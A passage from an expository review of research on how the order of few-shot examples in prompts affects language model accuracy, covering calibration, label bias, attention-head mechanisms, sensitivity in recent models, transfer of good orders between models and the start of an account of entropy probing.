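Tasks with two pieces of text per question are particularly difficult for contextual calibration. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that it failed on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and that paraphrase detection has the same problem. "N/A" might not be neutral in paraphrase detection because, if it fills both slots, the two texts are identical and "paraphrase" is arguably the correct answer.

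The other possible reason is that the order changes the ranking itself, so that some negative reviews score above positive ones in one order but not in another. No single threshold could correct that. Accuracy can't distinguish a bad ranking from a badly placed threshold, but the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive review scores higher can, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. If this share were the same for every order, order would affect only the lean. The four prompts in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* suggest that the lean accounts for much of the variation, but four prompts are too few to show how often that is true across orders.

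### In-context fixation

The pull of labels is most extreme when every example in the prompt has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six models with between 0.8 and 8 billion parameters. In the main task, each prompt contained eight short descriptions labeled "dog" or "cat", such as "barks, fetches sticks" for a dog. When all eight labels were "cat" and the test item described a dog, no model exceeded 12% accuracy. With equal numbers of both labels, accuracy ranged from 51% to 86%.

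Liu calls this collapse "fixation" and argues that the models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers. To test this, he replaced the labels with five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models then put 42% to 67% of the probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Majority label bias cannot explain this result, because no single word dominated the prompt.

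When a label does appear in the examples, its position matters a great deal. Liu took eight examples with the wrong label and replaced one with a correct example that had the missing label. This raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when the replacement was the last example, directly before the question, but had no effect when it was the first.

The jump to 100% is less impressive than it sounds because the accuracy figure counts only test items whose correct answer is the missing label. A model that answered "dog" to everything after seeing one final "dog" example would score 100% without learning to tell dogs from cats. The experiment does show that the last label can outweigh seven opposing ones, a more extreme version of what GPT-3 did with PPPN.

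Calibration reduced fixation on some tasks but not others. On Pythia-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, it raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task and from 0% to 60% on the dog and cat task, but accuracy on a negation task stayed at 0%. Liu concludes that the arithmetic failure was purely label bias and that the negation failure had another cause. That may be right, but a poor content-free estimate could also leave accuracy at 0%. Scores for only one class can't show whether the model still ranked the items correctly.

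Another of his results conflicts with recency bias. When the examples alternated strictly between "cat" and "dog", ending with "dog", Pythia models with at least one billion parameters were 72 to 81 points less accurate than with shuffled examples. The test items were descriptions of dogs, so a pull towards the last label should have helped. The models probably continued the alternation and answered "cat". A vote that gives later examples more weight cannot produce this result. Evidently, a model can respond to the whole pattern of labels as well as to the last few.

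Position also matters in tasks where there is no label to copy. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, asked Qwen3 and Llama 3 models to work out a hidden arithmetic operation from solved examples and apply it to new numbers. They then changed one example to follow a different operation and tested the models with it in each position. In this task and a second one with invented words, one such corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58 points. The size of the loss depended on the corrupted example's position.

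When the corrupted example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted operation in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. The models had to compute these answers from new numbers, so they were applying the corrupted example's rule, not just repeating its answer. Order can therefore change how much an example's content influences the prediction, and subtracting a constant preference for one label would not correct that.

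### What happens inside the models

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, looked for the heads that matter most when a model classifies sentences with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". They found 12 heads with a large effect in Llama-7B (1.2% of its heads) and 12 in GPT-J (2.7%). Disabling the heads that supported the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

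According to their account, these heads compare the test sentence with each example and copy the labels of the examples that match best. The more attention an example's label receives, the more it contributes to the answer. Majority label bias follows because a label that appears more often receives more attention in total. They attribute recency bias to positional encodings, which raise the attention scores of later examples.

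Yu and Ananiadou tested this by removing the positional part of the calculation from the 12 heads. The standard deviation of accuracy across four orders fell by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J, so most of the order effect remained. They suggest that some of the rest arises in earlier layers, where the model may already take in more information from nearby examples.

A transformer's design does not guarantee that late examples will have the most influence, because two parts of it have opposing effects. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that the causal mask favours early tokens, increasingly so in deeper layers. Distance-based positional encodings counteract this by reducing the influence of distant tokens.

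Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found that some attention heads oppose recency bias. They studied three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, about 90 "reader" heads copy labels from examples that resemble the test sentence. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first example to the last, so the last example gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much weight as the first. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the probability of the most recent label. When they disabled the brake heads, the model preferred the last label.

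With the brakes working and twelve examples in the prompt, reordering the examples did not change, on average, how strongly the model favoured the correct label. But in half of the prompts, it changed the odds of the correct label by a factor of more than 2.7. These changes cancelled out across prompts, so a model can be sensitive to order without having an overall recency bias.

These findings cover tasks with two labels, short sentences and at most twelve examples, and neither study of attention heads examined GPT-3. It is also unclear how training produces the brakes. Gao and Gao expected that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on prompts with many examples would strengthen the brakes, but after 400 training steps the brakes had about the same effect as after fine-tuning on prompts with few examples.

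## Does order still matter in newer models and with many examples?

In most models released since 2024, reordering the examples changes accuracy by a point or two, although some still show much larger changes. In 2021, spreads of ten points or more were common. The broadest measurements come from Li and colleagues, who in November 2025 tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5. They tried ten sets of examples in ten orders each and scored every prompt on 500 test items. Classification prompts had 8 to 28 examples, twice the number of labels, and maths prompts had eight.

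Order sensitivity here is the average standard deviation across different orders of the same examples, and selection sensitivity is the average standard deviation across different sets of examples in the same order. Averaged over all models and seven tasks, changing the order mattered almost as much as changing the examples, with an order sensitivity of 1.97 points and a selection sensitivity of 2.25.

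These two figures partly measure the same thing, because both include chance and whatever depends on the particular combination of examples and order. Suppose set A scores 80% in the first order and 70% in the second, while set B scores 70% in the first and 80% in the second. Both sets and both orders average 75%, yet accuracy is equally sensitive to the choice of set and to the order. The two figures would be expected to be nearly equal if few sets did well in every order and few orders suited every set.

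In maths, the choice of examples mattered more than their order. On GSM8K, sensitivity to order was 1.39 points, compared with 2.20 for selection. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the figures were 1.68 and 2.23. But on AG News they were almost identical, at 2.73 and 2.75.

Chance accounts for part of the spread in accuracy across orders. If several orders are equally good, but for any two of them the model is right under one and wrong under the other on a share d of the n test items, the standard deviation of accuracy across the orders is about √(d/2n). With 500 items and a d of 10%, that is 1.0 point. An order sensitivity of about one point, which many of the models had on many of the tasks, may therefore be a poor guide to which order would do better on new questions.

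### Large effects behind a small average

No model's order sensitivity on AG News was close to the average. Eight models had sensitivities between 0.7 and 1.2 points, and the other seven had sensitivities between 3.8 and 5.9. The more sensitive group includes five of the six models with two billion parameters or fewer. The table gives order sensitivity in points for some of the models that Li and colleagues tested. "DeepSeek distilled" is a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one, DeepSeek-R1.

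| Model | AG News | DBPedia | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 1B | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 5.9 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3.8 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

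Larger models tend to be more stable, but not on every task. Llama 3 8B looks less stable than the 1B and 3B models only because of DBPedia and a task about locations in New York Times articles. Without those two tasks, variation across orders averages 2.0 points for the 1B model, 1.6 for the 3B and 1.3 for the 8B. The 8B model did particularly badly on DBPedia, where it averaged 32.6% over 128 orders, compared with 77.9% for the 3B model. Even the 8B model's best order scored only 64.3%. Gemma-3 27B, the largest open model in the study, was the most stable model on AG News and DBPedia but the least stable on MMLU.

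In Li and colleagues' results, three models were more sensitive to order than GPT-5-nano, although they describe it as apparently the most order-sensitive. GPT-5-nano did have the largest gap in favor of order over selection, with an average effect of 2.34 points for order and 1.98 for selection. The only other model where order had the larger effect was the distilled 7B version of DeepSeek, at 2.87 points for order and 2.81 for selection.

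AG News also allows a rough comparison with results from 2021. Zhao and colleagues found standard deviations of 8.3 and 10.9 points on this task for the two sizes of GPT-3, using prompts that differed in both examples and order. Combining the two newer figures as if they were independent gives √(2.73² + 2.75²), or 3.9 points. This is less than half of either older figure, even though it is probably too high because it counts the combination effects twice.

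The prompts changed along with the models. The GPT-3 prompts had four examples with unequal numbers of each label, and the newer prompts had eight examples. Nobody seems to have tested GPT-3 and current models with the same experimental design, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models.

### Three or four examples

Example order can still change recent models' accuracy a lot when prompts are very short. *OptiSeq* (Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2025) tested all six orders of three examples on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy varied by about 12 points when the models wrote sequences of API calls (commands to other software), and by about 17 points in classification. When a user asked for Spanish-language action films and where to stream them, Llama 3 8B gave a different sequence of calls for each of the six orders, and only one was correct.

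These figures appear to be ranges, so they are not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' standard deviations. The range of six draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so ranges of 12 and 17 points correspond to standard deviations of roughly 5 and 7. Both are still more than twice the average Li and colleagues found.

The design of the prompts probably explains some of the remaining gap. The three classification tasks have four, five and six labels, so three examples always leave out at least one. Models are often less likely to give a label that is missing from the prompt, and a prompt this short contains few labels besides the last one. On the API task, an answer is correct only if the whole sequence of calls matches, so one changed call makes it wrong. Accuracy on this task also had room to rise or fall. With randomly chosen orders, Llama 3 8B scored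 44.0% on one of the two API collections and 40.8% on the other.

Bhope and colleagues also varied the number of examples from two to seven on the API task and concluded that adding examples did not reduce sensitivity to order. They used only 100 requests for this test, too few to rule out a modest decline.

A medical study shows how much the choice of measure matters. *Delta-KNN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B could detect Alzheimer's disease from transcripts of people describing a picture. Each prompt had two examples from patients and two from healthy people, and the researchers tried all 24 orders. The table shows accuracy with randomly chosen examples, in percent, except for the last two columns, which are in percentage points.

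| Data | Worst order | Mean | Best order | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSS, training part | 63.9 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| ADReSS, test part | 68.8 | 75.0 | 81.2 | 12.4 | 4.1 |
| Canary | 66.9 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 8.5 | 2.2 |

The first row's standard deviation is close to Li and colleagues' average of 1.97, but someone who saw only its 8.3-point range might think order mattered far more here.

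Chance could produce all of these spreads. The test part of ADReSS covers 48 people, so the best and worst orders are only six people apart. If equally good orders gave different answers for one person in six, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points. The other two collections have 108 and 130 people, and different answers for about one person in eight or fewer would be enough to produce their spreads. The experiment also drew new examples for each transcript, so the effects of order can cancel out across the test, as they can with retrieved examples.

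### Hundreds of examples

By 2024, some models could read prompts with a thousand or more short examples. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested such prompts on versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters, using five classification tasks with 6 to 151 labels. They shuffled the examples and counted how many predictions changed. On every task, the share of predictions that changed with 1,000 examples was less than half the share with 10.

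Part of this decline follows from higher accuracy. If a model has accuracy a with each of two orders, its answers can differ on at most 2(1 − a) of the questions, because whenever two answers differ, at least one is wrong. All of the answers can therefore change at 50% accuracy, but only a fifth can at 90%. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of one Llama 2 version by 36.8 points on average, so far fewer of its answers could change.

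Order may also matter less with many examples because the model mostly uses a long prompt to look up examples relevant to the question. With hundreds of examples, several relevant ones are probably spread across the prompt, so the position of any one matters less. An experiment by Bertsch and colleagues suggests this explanation. They restricted attention so that each example could draw only on a block of nearby examples, while the test question could still draw on all of them, and accuracy stayed nearly the same.

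Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, found that order had little effect in larger models. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B many examples in a random order, with those most similar to the question first, or with the most similar last. Classification scores averaged 53.9% with the random order, 53.4% with the most similar first and 53.9% with the most similar last. For multiple-choice reasoning, the averages were 65.0%, 64.1% and 64.8% in the same three orders, differences well within the variation between runs.

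This is good evidence that neither way of sorting by similarity beats a random order on average. It is weaker evidence that all orders are equally good. The averages cover several models and datasets, and sorting by similarity gives each question its own order, so gains in some cases can offset losses in others.

Order now has hardly any room to affect accuracy on the easiest tasks. SST-2 produced some of the widest spreads in 2021. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), five Llama models received 32 SST-2 examples, eight of them altered. They scored between 98.1% and 100% whether the altered examples were in random positions or in the middle, and the largest difference for any model was 1.6 points. Across the full set of placements, smaller models were more sensitive than larger ones. The experiment moved altered examples rather than reordering a fixed set, but with accuracy this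 high, reordering could not have changed much either.

### Sorting by label

Random shuffles do not show how much the worst order can lower accuracy. Bertsch and colleagues also grouped the examples by label. They report results for a Llama 2 version with a 32,000-token limit on Clinic-150, where the model classifies users' requests into 151 categories. With few examples, grouping made almost no difference, because most labels appeared once or not at all. The loss in accuracy grew as they added examples, reaching 25.7 points with 1,169. The same model scored up to 84.4% with shuffled examples.

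The attention experiment suggests a reason. If an example draws mainly on its neighbours, in a sorted prompt it draws mainly on examples with the same label. Bertsch and colleagues concluded that examples need neighbours with different labels.

Randomly shuffling a long prompt will practically never leave its examples sorted by label. With two positive and two negative reviews, two of the six possible label patterns are sorted, or a third of all orders. With two examples for each of ten labels, only about one order in 655 million is sorted. An experiment can therefore find that accuracy varies little across random orders even if the model fails badly on sorted ones. Someone who copies examples from a file organized by category would be using a sorted order, which the experiment probably didn't test.

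The bias towards labels that come later in the prompt can also persist when prompts are long. In *LongICLBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this bias when they tested 15 models on tasks with 28 to 174 labels. The positions of the examples greatly affected some models' results.

### Worked solutions

The long-prompt classification experiments mostly use short, labelled texts as examples. Prompts for maths problems often include worked solutions, with the reasoning written out between question and answer. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported that order matters more as the number of worked solutions grows.

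One study tested sets of up to 128 examples, putting each set in five random orders and measuring the standard deviation of accuracy. For classification, the standard deviation stayed low, as in the earlier studies. For the reasoning tasks, it grew with the number of examples, both in Qwen2.5-14B, which answers directly, and in Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning first.

They then repeated the test on a new set of examples. The solutions came from the dataset, the tested model or a stronger model. The largest prompts had 128 examples for number theory and 90 for geometry. The table gives the standard deviations in points.

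| Model | Task | Source of solutions | 16 | 32 | 64 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Number theory | Dataset | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | Number theory | Itself | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | Number theory | Stronger model | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | Dataset | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | Itself | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
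| Qwen2.5-14B | Geometry | Dataset | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Geometry | Itself | 1.19 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Geometry | Dataset | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Geometry | Itself | 0.72 | 1.13 | 1.62 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Geometry | Stronger model | 2.05 | 2.06 | 1.05 | 0.52 |

The table gives only mixed support for Chung and colleagues' statement that the same trends persist in these results. From the smallest prompts to the largest, the spread rises in five rows and falls in the other five. It rises in three of the four rows with solutions from the dataset, and falls in three of the four where the model wrote the solutions itself.

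Five orders are also too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. If the true value is 1.0, an estimate from five orders will fall between about 0.35 and 1.67 in 95% of cases. The change from 0.81 to 1.42 for Qwen3-8B could easily be due to chance. The steady rise from 0.61 to 2.01 is harder to attribute to chance, although it is the steepest of ten rows.

The source of the solutions affected Llama-3.1-8B much more than the number of examples did. With solutions from the dataset, its accuracy averaged between 22% and 33%, and the spread reached 8 points. With solutions it had written itself, its accuracy averaged about 36% and the spread never exceeded 1.7 points, even though all of them ended in a wrong answer. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily follow reasoning in its own style. That would also fit the smaller spread, but it does not explain why the spread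 grows with the number of examples.

To explain this, they propose that a good order moves gradually from one kind of problem to the next. They convert each example into a vector, trace a path through the vectors in prompt order, and measure the angle by which the path turns at each example. Orders with smaller average angles tended to score higher. They suggest that results vary more with more examples because a longer random order is more likely to contain sharp turns.

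The argument has a gap. An average over the 126 angles of a 128-example prompt should vary less between random orders than an average over the 14 angles of a 16-example prompt, so by this measure, random orders of a long prompt resemble one another more than those of a short prompt do. Accuracy would become less stable only if smoothness mattered much more in long prompts.

Their most direct test compared a smooth order with one built to turn sharply, using the same examples. It included GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than the others in this section's experiments on worked solutions. With 16 geometry examples, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% with the smooth order and 72.7% with the sharp one, a gap of 7.7 points. The gap fell to 4.4 points with 32 examples, and was 0.5 and 0.6 points with 64 and 128. On number theory, it stayed between 1.9 and 3.2 points. Order can evidently still affect a strong reasoning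 model, but on geometry the effect shrank as the prompt grew. Each result comes from a single order of each kind, and the researchers designed the two to differ, so the gaps do not show how much accuracy would vary across random orders.

### The strongest models of 2026

Few studies have tested example order on the most capable models. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) ran a small test on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, as a side experiment in an audit of 18 models that mainly reordered answer options, documents and images. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of questions whose answer changes in at least one of the orders tried. This is stricter than measuring the change in overall accuracy, where gains and losses can cancel.

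On GSM8K, at most one question in 200 flipped. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, between 32% and 54% of 156 problems did. The researchers think this is because a maths problem has one right answer, while a program can take many equivalent forms, and the order of the examples may influence which form the model prefers. If so, many of the flips on HumanEval would not be errors.

Some flips may also be unrelated to order, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Paruchuri and colleagues checked for this in other kinds of reordering by sending the same order six times. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 11% of medical questions with retrieved evidence when the order stayed the same, and on 20% when it varied. Paruchuri and colleagues report no such check for the few-shot test, so it is unknown how many of the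 HumanEval flips were due to order.

No one appears to have published a test of example order on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Results for smaller models vary too much between tasks to show how sensitive these three are to order.

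## Does a good order for one model or task work for another?

An order that works well for one model can fail badly on another, but published tests do not show how often this happens. Comparing 24 orders on a few hundred test items takes thousands of predictions. If the best order for a small, cheap model also suited a larger one, a user could make most of those predictions on the small model.

Lu and colleagues concluded that good orders do not transfer between models. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) repeats this as a general finding that the best order depends on the model, but the original evidence comes from a single set of four film reviews.

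### Ranking the same 24 orders on different models

Lu and colleagues used four SST-2 reviews, two positive and two negative, as examples and measured the accuracy of all 24 orders on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One order scored 88.7% on the 1.5B GPT-2 but 51.6% on the 0.8B version.

To compare two models on all the orders at once, they used Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each accuracy with its rank and measures how well the two rankings agree. If no accuracies are tied, the formula is

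ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0. Here is an invented example with four orders.

| Order | Accuracy on model 1 | Rank | Accuracy on model 2 | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 75 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 80 | 2 | 85 | 1 | 1 |
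| C | 70 | 3 | 55 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 60 | 4 | 65 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. A and B rank above C and D for both models, but the ranking within each pair differs.

The rankings of example orders for the 2.7B and 175B versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. Lu and colleagues describe the rankings as seemingly random, even for different sizes of the same model. By contrast, *RealFin* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, reports an average correlation of 0.91 between ten models' rankings of question types by difficulty.

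Lu and colleagues then compared the six label patterns, from PPNN to NNPP, in the same way. They again found seemingly random correlations between models and concluded that no label pattern works well across models. This could happen even if all the models had the same recency bias, because the best pattern also depends on each model's fixed preference for one label.

### How much can these correlations show?

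Unrelated rankings of only a few items often correlate strongly by chance. With six patterns, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so two models' rankings could differ by at most two swaps between neighbouring patterns. If the models' rankings were only moderately similar, most correlations would fall below this threshold, and the results could easily look random.

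The threshold is about 0.41 for 24 orders. Lu and colleagues say they used all 24 in this test, but in their main experiments they ran the 175B model on only 12 orders of each set. With 12 orders, the threshold would be about 0.59.

A correlation below the threshold is also not evidence that different orders work well for different models. Even with 24 orders, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.36 to 0.44.

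A bigger problem is that the 175B model's accuracy on SST-2 barely changes with the order. Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so a difference of one review can count as much as a difference of 20 percentage points. If model 2 in the example had scored 94.1%, 94.5%, 93.4% and 93.8% on a test of 256 reviews, the correlation would still be 0.6, even though only one review would separate each rank from the next.

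In Lu and colleagues' main results, the 175B model's standard deviation on SST-2 is 0.6 points. Chance alone could produce a spread that small, so the model's ranking of the orders is probably mostly noise.

Noise in either ranking pulls the correlation towards zero. The reliability of a model's scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between orders. If the two models' reliabilities are r₁ and r₂, then approximately

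measured correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂).

If reliability were 0.9 for the 2.7B model and 0.1 for the 175B model, a true correlation of 1 would be measured as 0.3, which is below the threshold. A result near zero is therefore likely whether or not good orders transfer between these two models.

The other ten tasks would not have suited this pair much better. The 175B model's standard deviation exceeded five points only on Subj and CB, and the 2.7B model did no better than guessing on Subj or than always giving the most frequent label on CB. The 0.8B and 1.5B versions of GPT-2 are a more informative pair, with standard deviations of 10.3 and 10.8 points on SST-2.

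### The order that fell from 88.7% to 51.6%

The 37-point fall between those two GPT-2 models is stronger evidence than the correlation of 0.05, because the fall is about ten times its standard error if both models were tested on 256 reviews.

Across the five sets of reviews in the main experiments, the 0.8B model averaged 74.5% and the 1.5B model 66.8%, so the smaller model was not simply worse at the task. With this order, the larger model scored about 22 points above its average and the smaller model 23 points below its own. Because the averages cover several sets, they are only a rough guide to how the models did with this one.

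But this is only one order, and Lu and colleagues probably chose it because the fall was so large. Suppose that two models agreed on the relative ranking of 23 orders, and the remaining order was the best for one model and the worst for the other. That order would differ by 23 ranks and each of the others by one, so the squared differences would add up to 23² + 23, or 552, and the rank correlation would still be 0.76. Lu and colleagues' example shows that copying an order to another model without testing it is risky, but the two models could still agree about most of the other orders.

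### Newer models and individual test items

Bhope and colleagues made a similar comparison on a different task, testing all six orders of three AG News articles on three newer models. The best order varied between models. An order that worked well for Llama 3 8B could do worse on Granite 20B, an IBM model designed for code. The study did not calculate rank correlations, and with only six orders, a correlation would again have to reach 0.89 to be statistically significant.

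They also found that the best order varied from one test item to another. Some of this variation would occur even if one order were better overall. Suppose order A scores 75% and order B scores 70%, with only A right on 10% of the items and only B right on 5%. B is the better choice for that 5%, but a user who has to pick one order should still pick A.

Choosing a separate order for each item could raise accuracy further, but only with a way to tell which order suits which item. Some differences between items may also be too unstable to use, because when a model gives two labels almost equal probability, a small change anywhere in the prompt can change its answer.

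### What is "the same order" when the examples differ?

Lu and colleagues also write that good orders do not transfer across tasks, but their correlation tests cover only SST-2. Li and colleagues tested transfer across tasks directly with nine open models and two collections of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. They took the order that did best on one collection and used it on the other, with eight examples in each prompt. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over the nine models.

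| Test questions | Average order | Best order for this collection | Best order from the other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.0 | 43.9 | 40.0 |
| MATH | 14.8 | 18.8 | 14.5 |

The best order for one collection scored about four points above average on that collection, though some of that gain may be luck from picking the highest of many scores. It did no better than a random order on the other collection. The result was similar for each model. The best order for MATH never changed a model's GSM8K accuracy by more than half a point, and the best order for GSM8K lowered MATH accuracy for six models and raised it for three.

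A few individual results are hard to interpret. Llama 3 1B averaged only 0.9% on MATH, so a bad order could hardly lower its score. The distilled 7B version of DeepSeek averaged 16.6% on GSM8K in this test but 68.3% in another of Li and colleagues' experiments, also with eight examples. Something other than the order probably caused most of that difference.

The main difficulty is that the two prompts contain different problems. Li and colleagues listed each set of problems alphabetically and applied the same permutation to both lists, so if the permutation starts with 3, each prompt opens with the third problem in its list. One of those problems might be short and easy and the other long and hard, so there is little reason to expect a good permutation to transfer. The test shows that a list of position numbers is not worth reusing, but not whether some meaningful feature of a good order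 would help on both sets.

An order can carry over to new examples only if it is defined by something the old and new examples share, such as a label pattern. In classification tasks, Li and colleagues sort the examples by label before permuting them, so applying the same permutation to two sets gives them the same label pattern. However, they tested transfer only on maths problems, which have no labels.

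A rule for sorting examples can transfer where a fixed permutation does not, if the rule raises accuracy on several tasks. Chung and colleagues found that orders without sharp turns between worked solutions tended to score higher, and anyone can sort a new set of solutions to avoid such turns. They measure the turns with a separate embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, so the order does not depend on which model answers the questions.

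### Orders of instructions and unlabelled items

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether the rankings of example orders correlate across current models. The closest results are about the order of other parts of the prompt.

In *Permutation-based Reasoning and Intelligence Search Method (PRISM)*, Mambwe (2026) tested six one-sentence instructions for solving maths problems, including one to plan, one to compute and one to give the answer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the 720 orders scored between 6.3% and 96.9% on the same 32 GSM8K questions. Mambwe then tried the best of these orders on three other models. They beat random orders on all three, although the exact rankings varied. The 95% intervals for the advantage were 1.3 to 5.1 points for Qwen3-30B, 0.3 to 11.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.8 to 23.4 for Gemma-3-27B.

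The effects of order also transferred somewhat between tasks. Mambwe calculated the average GSM8K accuracy for each instruction in each position and used these averages to score whole orders. The scores had a correlation of 0.43 with accuracy on harder problems from MATH-500.

Instructions have a natural order, which probably explains much of this. Accuracy averaged 43.5% when the instruction to answer came first and 87.0% when it came last. Any model that follows the steps in order will tend to do badly if it has to answer before it calculates. Film reviews have no natural order, so there is less reason to expect the same arrangement to work best for different models.

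*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested label patterns in prompts that contain many items for the model to process, instead of solved examples. The researchers placed items with different labels in set positions, and each model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between its best and worst patterns. Among four representative patterns, none was the worst for every model, but more than half of the models did worst when the items with the majority label were in the middle. If the models had nothing in common, about a quarter would be expected to do worst on any given pattern. This suggests that label patterns can affect different models in partly similar ways, at least on this kind of task.

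### A test that could settle the question

A better test would use models whose accuracy clearly changes with the order of the examples. One candidate is Qwen3-8B. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested it on 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples in five orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, a much wider range than chance would produce.

Verma ran this test on only one model, and the low scores may come from scoring errors. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-14B, the MMLU score was 21.1% with a scoring method that did not suit the prompt format and 77.2% with one that did. Researchers would need to check that changing the order affects the model's answers and not just how well the scoring program reads them.

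The researchers could then draw ten sets of four examples and run all 24 orders of each set on every model, with the test questions split randomly into two halves. For each model, they would rank the orders by accuracy on each half, and the correlation between the two rankings would show how reliable that model's ranking is. To measure agreement between two models, they would correlate the first model's ranking on one half with the second model's ranking on the other. Using different halves keeps the effects of particular questions from making the models look more alike than they are.

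If r₁₂ is the correlation between the models and r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities, an estimate of the true correlation is

r₁₂ / √(r₁ × r₂).

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the denominator is 0.63. A measured correlation of 0.6 would mean the models agree almost completely, while 0.05 would mean they hardly agree. If either reliability were close to zero, the test could not show whether the two models agree.

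Using ten sets would also make the estimate more precise. If the rankings were unrelated, the average of ten correlations would fall within about 0.13 of zero 95% of the time, compared with 0.41 for a single set. The researchers could also check whether the same label patterns do well with different examples.

Someone choosing a prompt would most need to know how much accuracy they gain by borrowing an order from another model. The researchers could find the best order for a small model, then compare its accuracy on a larger model with the larger model's average accuracy over all 24 orders. If the borrowed order reliably beat that average across the ten sets, searching on the small model could be worthwhile even if the two models' rankings of the orders agreed only moderately.

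## How does entropy probing choose an order without labelled data?

Entropy probing compares orders by the labels a model predicts for texts it generated itself. It needs no labelled examples beyond those in the prompt. Lu and colleagues developed it for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the orders it picked beat the average order in most of their tests. However, neither of its two scores measures accuracy, and a model that guesses at random can get the maximum on both.

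### Why not just use labels?

Choosing an order on a development set takes a few hundred extra labels. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) calls this "tuned" few-shot learning and argues that it does not count as few-shot learning. Someone who has those labels could also train on them, so the fair comparison is with a classifier trained on the same total number of labels. In "true" few-shot learning, the user has only the examples in the prompt.

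Those few examples are a poor guide for choosing a prompt. Perez and colleagues tested nine models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, using five examples of each type of fact to choose among about a dozen wordings. One of their methods was cross-validation, which holds back one example at a time and measures how well the model predicts its answer from the others. On average, it closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. For most of the models, the chosen wording beat the average one only about 56% of the time.

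That experiment averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples, so it tested the choice of wording, not the choice of order. Cross-validation is even less suited to choosing an order, because holding out one of four examples leaves an order of three, which is a different prompt from the one being tested.

### How the procedure works

Lu and colleagues get around the shortage of labels by having the model generate new inputs. For a set of four labelled reviews, the steps are:

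1. List the candidate orders. Four reviews have 24, so all of them are candidates. For larger sets, draw 24 orders at random.
2. Turn each order into a prompt with no test review at the end, and let the model continue it. After four reviews with labels, a likely continuation is a fifth review with a label. Stop when the model reaches the end of an example or has produced 128 tokens.
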